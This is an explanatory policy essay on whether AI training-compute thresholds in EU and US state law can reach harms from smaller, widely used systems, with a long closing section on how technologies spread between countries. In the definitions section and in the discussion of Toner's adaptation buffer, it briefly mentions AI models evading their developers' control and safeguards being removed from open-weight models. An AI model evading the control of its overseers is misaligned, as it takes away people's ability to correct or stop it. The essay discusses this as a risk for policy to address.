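# Can training-compute thresholds cover the risks of widespread AI use below the frontier?

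## What a compute threshold is, and what it would mean to cover a risk

A compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers whose models cross the line take on extra duties, such as testing the models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a regulator. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such thresholds since 2024. Much of the AI that people encounter in daily life falls below them, such as software that scores loan applications or small language models in phone apps. People disagree about whether thresholds can address harm from this larger group of systems.

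### Counting computation

A modern AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. This total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, which is why the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour it over separate limits on model size and data.

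*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares total training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in European law. Ten thousand such chips, working in parallel with no loss of efficiency, would need a little under twelve days.

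Most training compute usually goes into pre-training, when the model processes a very broad body of text or images. Developers then use smaller amounts to refine the model through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Each answer the finished model gives takes a far smaller amount, called inference compute. With hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds now in force count only training compute, so the number of users doesn't affect whether a model crosses them.

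Whether a threshold applies also depends on the kind of model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, has a general range of outputs and can adapt to many distinct tasks. The EU's near-equivalent term is "general-purpose AI model". Neither term covers narrow systems, however much computation they took to train. For example, the Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it only plays chess or only forecasts weather.

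"Frontier" is a looser term. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, distinguishes definitions based on relative capability from those based on compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. US state legislators use compute, so a model that crosses their threshold is still legally a "frontier model" long after better ones have appeared.

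The law journal article gives several practical reasons for basing a threshold on compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, others can verify it afterwards, and large amounts cost so much that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Compute also tracks ability, up to a point. As it rises, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though a user who needs the right sum often has no use for a partly correct one. The article concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that it needs a mechanism for updating.

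### The lines in force

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute, and it concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality. The obligations on providers of these models are mainly paperwork. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

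Safety duties begin at the higher threshold, which the Act itself sets. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Otherwise the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

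The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. On paper, then, the European threshold is a presumption that officials can override in either direction, and wide use is one ground for doing so.

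Many more models reach the lower of the two European thresholds than the higher one. Rijo reports that Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. At about the same time, it had counted at least 201 models for the 10^23 threshold, with another 126 possible, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

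California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report on release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the relevant authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with their affiliates, have heavier duties. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally.

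The bill began wider. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that its sponsors, facing opposition, dropped foundation models below the compute line, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in its amended form of March 2026, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 use the same 10^26 line and the same revenue test. Illinois put the audits back. The main differences appear in a comparison by a law firm, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

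| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

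The United States has state compute thresholds but no federal one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in operation anywhere, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. An order of June 2026 set up a government review of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily.

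### The harms legislators had in mind

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, and New York and Illinois copied the definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

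- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Each condition excludes something. Harm that builds up over thousands of separate cases will rarely count as a single incident, and a cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help falls outside the second item. Information that the public could get in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

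The EU's definition of systemic risk covers many more kinds of damage, including serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the Act limits the term to risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so an equally large harm from an ordinary model does not count.

Both choices were deliberate. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

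### AI behind the frontier

Non-frontier AI is a mixed category, and its parts stand in different relations to a compute line.

Predictive systems estimate a number or sort people and things into classes. Rent-setting software, for example, estimates what a flat will fetch and recommends a price to the landlord. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York passed a law in 2025 barring landlords from agreeing not to compete on rents, including through algorithms. This is a deployment rule, which applies when a system is used, whatever its training compute. No compute threshold would cover rent-setting software, even if legislators lowered it close to zero, because the software is not a foundation model.

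Small generative models can produce text or images with far less training compute than large ones. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines list eight such models as reference points for the 10^23 FLOP threshold. They have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The one trained with the most compute would need about 15 times as much to reach the EU's upper threshold and about 150 times as much to reach California's. A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also bring many more developers under regulation.

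Last year's frontier models are a different case. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was among the most capable systems of its day, and OpenAI classed the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology. By the Frontier Model Forum's definition, it is now one of the older models that a new model must outperform to count as frontier, but it has not become any safer. Models like it may well be above a compute threshold, because the number of operations used to train them does not fall as they age, so a non-frontier model is not necessarily below the threshold.

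### How a threshold can miss a harm

Coverage is the share of a risk that a rule reaches. It depends on which systems the rule applies to and what duties it imposes on their developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that models above the threshold account for 40 per cent of some harm, and that the duties on their developers address a quarter of that. Coverage is then 10 per cent. This figure doesn't account for whether developers comply or whether compliance prevents any harm.

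One way a compute threshold can miss a harm is that the model involved falls below it. The developer then has no duties under the threshold law, and the regulator may never hear of the harm. Under California's statute, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical incidents in foundation models that are not frontier models. Only frontier developers must report, so a company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duty to report at all. Lowering the threshold would help with small generative models but not with predictive systems.

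Harm can also come from a model well above the line, through a use that the developer's duties do not cover. For example, a gang might use a frontier chatbot to write persuasive messages and empty the savings accounts of several thousand people. The developer's framework need not address these thefts, because humans supervise them, which puts them outside the second item in California's definition, and several thousand small thefts are hard to describe as one incident. SB 53 binds developers, so it places no duties on the gang, or on a hospital or employer that uses the same model carelessly. The restrictions on use that developers must publish may do some good here, but the Act leaves their content to the developer. In the EU, a provider's assessment of systemic risk might cover large-scale fraud, and separate rules for high-risk uses bind some of the organisations that deploy AI.

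The remaining failure is that a threshold may catch the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models that have the same capability and fall below the line. This can happen as algorithms become more efficient, because the same ability then takes less training compute. It can also happen through distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered distilled models, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out the definition it used. The final version left them out when the governor and the bill's sponsor aligned it with California's law.

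Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add another route. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the EU's upper threshold by itself. Someone whose modification takes less compute has none of a provider's duties, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

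Periodic updating may not fix this. The Commission must amend the European threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The California Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions still fit models "at the frontier". Both reviews tie the threshold to the best current models. If the frontier advances and the threshold rises with it, a capability that worried legislators in 2025 ends up further below the threshold than before. To track a fixed level of danger, the threshold would have to fall as methods improved, and it would cover more developers each year.

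Supporters of thresholds answer that early scrutiny has value even if the capability later spreads. The law journal article argues that careful work on frontier models may give developers and governments time to understand a new danger, and if necessary to build defences, before many others can reproduce it. On that view, a threshold's value depends on how long this head start lasts and whether anyone uses it.

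## Three accounts of where AI harm concentrates

How much risk a compute threshold can cover depends on where harm arises, and researchers disagree about that. Under the frontier account, the gravest dangers are likely to appear first in the few models trained with the most compute. Under the deployment account, harm depends mainly on how people use a system and what safeguards surround it. The sequence account combines parts of both. Dangerous abilities start at the frontier and then spread to models trained with less compute, so attention to the frontier gives people time to prepare.

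### The frontier account

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest argument for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more training compute correlates with lower prediction error, lower error with stronger abilities, and stronger abilities with greater risk. The last correlation holds because a more capable model is more useful to someone planning an attack, and because more people rely on it, so its failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler concede that capable models also tend to be more accurate and harder to trick, and that nobody has the data to say whether these benefits outweigh the added risk.

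Their next premise is that the largest training runs are few because they are expensive. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a final run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in this range won't exempt small firms forever, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At that pace, the same run would cost about a tenth as much after seven years, even if training methods did not improve.

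The remaining premise concerns timing. Compute can be estimated before training, while a capability test needs a trained model and a count of users needs a released one. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much weaker, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

This timing matters most for what Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon gain. The article appeared in 2024, soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had questioned the use of compute thresholds. It proposes that regulators set the threshold just above the compute used to train the best existing models and have developers test every model beyond it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold.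 The alternative, testing every new model, would cost start-ups a great deal and mostly examine models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

The people who defend compute thresholds do not expect them to cover most everyday harm. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and, like the law journal article, want a threshold to serve only as an initial filter. The precautions a developer must keep would then depend on test results. They also write that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on compute. In their view, discrimination in hiring, education and public services calls for rules on those uses, copyright and privacy duties should bind all general-purpose models, and criminal and liability law should apply whatever a model's size. According to the Transformer article, thresholds also cannot handle sexual deepfakes or racial bias.

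Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could combine training compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, though user numbers are known only after release. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

The frontier account would be seriously weakened if a grave danger appeared first in a model trained with modest compute. Biology is an obvious place to look for such a case. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. Data quality matters more for these tools, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for them.

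President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reported that one model had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material. Both points show that compute is a poor guide to risk in a field where legislators fear mass casualties, though neither shows that small biological models are dangerous.

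Improvements after the main training run pose a different problem for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, access to tools and similar additions can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU's upper threshold, could match an unimproved model trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler reply that developers improve their largest models too, so the ranking of models by ability changes little.

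According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model below the training-compute threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its operator uses far more inference compute, the computation that goes into each answer. The gains can level off, and a model of GPT-4's ability may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Legislators could count inference compute as well, but then a system's legal status would depend on how someone was using it, which would be close to a deployment rule.

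### The deployment account

Hooker rejects the idea that risk belongs to a model by itself. If two developers use the same number of operations but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a compute threshold treats the two models alike. Commercial products also chain several models together, connect them to search engines and let them operate other software, and most of this adds little or nothing to the training compute. Hooker adds that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but that both effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP.

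Hooker also warns that regulators have few technical staff, and that time spent on hypothetical future models takes them away from systems already in use. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short policy paper based on Hooker's essay, repeats this warning. Cohere develops language models, so it had an interest in how governments regulated developers, and Hooker led its research arm at the time. The paper's contrast with medicine is still fair. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because they have good evidence linking weight to harm, and nobody has comparable evidence for thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

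Hooker objected that almost no model in use met the thresholds. That was true in July 2024, but within a year dozens were above the European one. She proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that is adjusted each year to the models released, and judging models on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This might rank general-purpose models better, but a careless landlord or hospital could do as much damage with a low-ranked model as with a high-ranked one.

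Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually and under human control. They separate invention, the development of new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use grows.

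These stages move at very different speeds. Laboratories may improve their methods every few months, but organisations have to change their routines, train staff and satisfy regulators before a new method affects much of what they do. Factories saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. The delay remains even when a product is available to the public. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day.

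Two conclusions about harm follow from this. The first is that old, simple systems may do much of the damage in high-stakes settings. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital tool from Epic, a medical software company, designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave physicians many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on the diagnosis it was meant to anticipate. As with rent-setting software, no compute threshold would cover this tool. Testing it in real wards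 exposed the fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other conclusion is that defences beyond the model, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training, are more reliable against deliberate misuse than safety training. A fraudster targeting a company's employees might ask a model to collect public facts about them and then write each a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests, and the model usually can't tell the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in safety training, because it reduces biased output and slows down casual attackers.

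Critics have disputed that slow diffusion makes AI's risks manageable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs and growth but rejected the one about safety, arguing that AI has dangers that even its developers don't foresee. He concluded that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

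Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or win over a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They cite programs that find software flaws automatically, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download, yet which became standard tools for defence. They admit that the precedent is mixed. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

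Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years, raises a separate objection. He sees the main question as whether AI systems will speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way.

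Other events would count against them too. One person might cause a disaster with a newly released model before any organisation had adopted it. A model might do serious damage during its developer's own tests, before deployment. Or hospitals, courts and utilities might hand over important decisions to AI faster than regulators could respond.

The deployment account is compatible with some rules on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on use, but they make an exception for transparency, and they support adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protections. The publication and incident-reporting duties in California's SB 53 fit that list fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to stop powerful models from spreading because they think this would concentrate power in a few companies and deprive defenders of good tools.

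### The sequence account

Both previous accounts can be right about the same ability at different times. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains how in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Tracking how fast the best AI is advancing is a frontier target, and a government can do it by watching the biggest training runs. Stopping novices from hacking a power grid or engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability target. The best model keeps getting more expensive, but any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach after someone first reaches it.

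Toner compares this with an imaginary world where nuclear weapons need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controlling a fixed AI capability permanently would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

She proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During that time a government knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and it can help utilities repair their computer systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

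Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release and by testing for dangerous abilities earlier. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller list of defences. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Limits on models act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. In the paper's example of adaptation, a criminal uses AI to send deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, which makes the attack harder to attempt. It can train staff to spot such messages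 and restrict access to sensitive files, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief learns less.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on limits alone. The number of capable developers grows as costs fall, and regulators could not sensibly supervise them all. Safeguards fail because users find ways around them, thieves may steal a model, and anyone with the parameters can cheaply train the safeguards away. Limits also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists. Heim, who wrote the main defence of compute thresholds, is a co-author, which suggests the two positions are compatible.

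Toner was arguing against permanent restrictions rather than for compute thresholds, but thresholds fit naturally into her scheme. Duties to test and report can show which abilities are about to spread, and the EU's duty to guard a model against theft can delay the spread a little. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold requires a hospital, a water company or a health ministry to act on the warning.

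The scheme depends on the buffer lasting long enough to build defences. Toner writes that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. These estimates measure different things, since many people can pay to use a model long before they can run it at home. A few months may be enough to fix a known flaw in widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment across a hospital system.

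Toner names several ways the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several threats might arrive at once. She also says the strategy doesn't cover AI systems escaping human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to that. One can add harms that don't appear first in frontier models. The sepsis tool, for example, involved no giant training run that could have given early warning.

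### Comparing everyday harm with a rare catastrophe

Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh frequent small harms against a disaster that may never happen. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 500 million people use AI in everyday life and that it seriously harms 2 in every million of them each year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted catastrophe would seriously harm a million people, and that its yearly probability is either 0.5 per cent or 0.05 per cent. The expected harm is the number of people harmed multiplied by the probability, which is the average over many imagined years.

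| Illustrative case | Calculation | Expected serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 500 million × 2 per million | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe, 0.5% a year | 1 million × 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Catastrophe, 0.05% a year | 1 million × 0.0005 | 500 |

If the annual chance of the catastrophe is one in 200, it accounts for five times as much expected harm as everyday use. If the chance is one in 2,000, it accounts for half as much. The two are equal at one in 1,000. Two people could therefore agree about every other fact in the example and still disagree about which problem is bigger, because they estimate this chance differently.

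Observed cases would establish the everyday figure fairly quickly. If hospitals, police and regulators recorded every case, and the cases were independent, one year's count would usually fall within about 60 of the expected 1,000. Real records of AI harm are far from complete, but better reporting would improve them.

The same year of records would provide almost no information about the likelihood of the catastrophe. Someone who starts the year thinking that 0.5 per cent and 0.05 per cent are equally likely to be the true annual probability should still give the higher figure a 49.9 per cent chance if no catastrophe occurs. It would take about 154 years without a catastrophe to make the lower figure twice as likely as the higher one, and the technology would be vastly different by then. A year without a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that fears about the frontier were exaggerated.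 It isn't evidence that thresholds worked either, because such a year was likely with or without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of policy are also uncertain, since restricting access to a model might prevent an attack or might deprive defenders of the tool they needed to stop one. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

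That advice is sensible where such policies exist, and better incident reporting is probably one of them. But it doesn't remove the need for judgement. A government that spent all of a fixed budget on everyday harm would be acting as if the catastrophe were improbable or impossible to prevent, even if no one had estimated the probabilities.

Even if catastrophe is likely, a compute threshold might not cover it. If four in five of the catastrophes behind the example's 5,000 expected harms involved a smaller model below the threshold, some time after a larger model first showed the ability, a law that worked perfectly on models above the threshold would directly address only 1,000 of those harms. That is the same number as everyday use causes in the example. Preventing the other 4,000 would depend on how people had responded to the warning from the larger model.

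## How earlier technologies, and their harms, spread between countries

How much AI harm arises outside the few companies that train the largest models depends partly on how AI spreads, and the spread of earlier technologies offers some evidence about that. Economists distinguish when a technology reaches a country from how heavily people there use it. Over the past 200 years, new technologies have come to reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap between them in how heavily people use those technologies has mostly grown.

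Fast arrival and heavy use both matter for a compute threshold, because fast arrival shortens the period in which only a few developers have a new ability, and heavy use multiplies whatever harm each use does. Neither shows how dangerous a single use is. The histories of particular technologies are a better guide to that, and cars and nuclear material make a useful contrast.

### The shape of a diffusion curve

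The older way to study diffusion was to count adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Its share of the corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. But counting adopters doesn't measure how much each one uses a technology, so a company where one worker has a computer counts the same as a company where everyone has one.

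*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes a data set that measures how much each technology is used, rather than how many adopters it has. The data cover 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, with figures such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or card payments per person. Researchers could properly test whether use followed an S-curve for 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, and the curve fitted badly in 53 per cent of them.

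Amounts follow a different pattern. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for electricity in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya all bend in much the same way. They look like copies of one curve that someone has moved down and to the right by different distances. A short formula describes them:

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so the expression in brackets is the number of years since the technology reached the country. The technology determines b, a steady yearly trend, and c, which sets how sharply the curve bends, and both are the same in every country. Only a and D differ between countries. A larger a raises the whole curve, meaning heavier use, while a larger D moves it to the right, meaning later arrival.

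The bend distinguishes late arrival from light use. The last term adds c divided by the years since arrival to each year's growth rate. Use therefore grows fast just after a technology arrives in a country and then its growth slows, whereas changing a does not affect growth. For example, if b were zero and c were one, use would equal a country's intensity multiplied by the years since arrival.

| Invented country | Arrival | Intensity | Use in 1940 | Use in 1950 | Use in 2000 |
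|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, heavy user | 1900 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Late, heavy user | 1930 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Early, light user | 1900 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 50 |

In 1940 the late, heavy user has the lowest use of the three countries, which could be mistaken for a lack of interest in the technology. Its faster growth shows that it started late. Its use doubles over the next ten years, while use in the other two countries grows by 25 per cent. It catches up with the light user in 1960 and then overtakes it. The light user never exceeds half the level of the early, heavy user.

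*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) applies the method to merchant steam and motor ships, with lags measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. The American curve was already fairly flat when the data began, so the estimated arrival is early, in 1813. Argentina's curve is steeper, which gives 1868, and Japan's is steeper still, which gives 1901. The estimate for Nigeria is 1959. By these estimates, in 1920 Argentina had had the ships for 52 years and Japan for 19, so the last term of the formula would have made Japanese shipping grow about 2.7 times as fast as Argentina's. Japan's curve also lies above Argentina's, which means that Japan used the ships more heavily despite adopting them later.

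An arrival date estimated from a curve can be far from the first recorded use. Japan owned steamships in the 1850s, almost half a century before its estimated arrival date. The formula explains only 14 per cent of the variation in Japan's tonnage, compared with 95 per cent for the United States. Japan lost nearly all of its merchant fleet in the Second World War, and the formula has no term for such a loss.

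Rich countries buy more of almost everything, so comparing use alone would largely reflect income. Comin and Mestieri therefore add national income and wages to the formula. They estimate b and c from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, then hold them fixed while estimating a and D for every other country. They compare each country's a with the average for 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, Australia and New Zealand. They rescale the difference to compare technologies such as ships and telephones, and correct it for late arrival.

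The result is an index of intensity on which the Western average is 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent means that use is low even after allowing for the country's income, and the unadjusted gap in use per person is often much larger. In 1990, for example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949.

### Arrival has converged and use has diverged

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimate how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries and how widely they were used after they arrived. The technologies run from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The adoption lag averages 42 years overall, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet.

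They report that non-Western countries use technologies 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones. That figure probably understates the gap, because it averages all 1,189 usable estimates, and about a quarter of those are for Western countries, whose average is 100 per cent by definition. Without them, the average is roughly 36 per cent.

Comin and Mestieri then ask how lags and intensity have changed with the date of invention. Their fitted trends imply the following values for a technology invented at either end of the period:

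| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from 42 years to about 3, while the difference in intensity more than doubled on the logarithmic scale. Individual technologies deviate widely from these trends. Across all countries, including Western ones, the average intensity is 83 per cent for spindles, 34 per cent for telephones, 27 per cent for cars and 47 per cent for the internet.

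*If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, a 2014 draft by Comin and Mestieri, compares countries' adoption curves for individual technologies. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers is only 11 years behind the American one. The vertical gap between the curves, however, is larger for computers, at 1.6 on the logarithmic scale compared with 0.9 for ships. This means that, relative to the size of its economy, Britain had about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States had about 5 times as many computers as Vietnam.

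The divergence in use had large effects on income. In 1820 average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, the model produced about three quarters of this widening. Late arrival accounted for about half of the model's widening in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth the gap grew because of differences in intensity. If relative intensity had stayed at its initial level, the income gap in the model would have been about the same in 2000 as in 1820. Most of the economic benefit of a technology evidently comes from using it heavily rather than simply having it.

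Countries can catch up within each technology and still end up further apart on newer technologies than they did on older ones. The finding above can therefore hold alongside an earlier study that seems to contradict it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 per cent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence is three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. In the invented example, the late, heavy user rises from a quarter of the leader's level to 70 per cent as the effect of late arrival wears off, while the light user stays at half.

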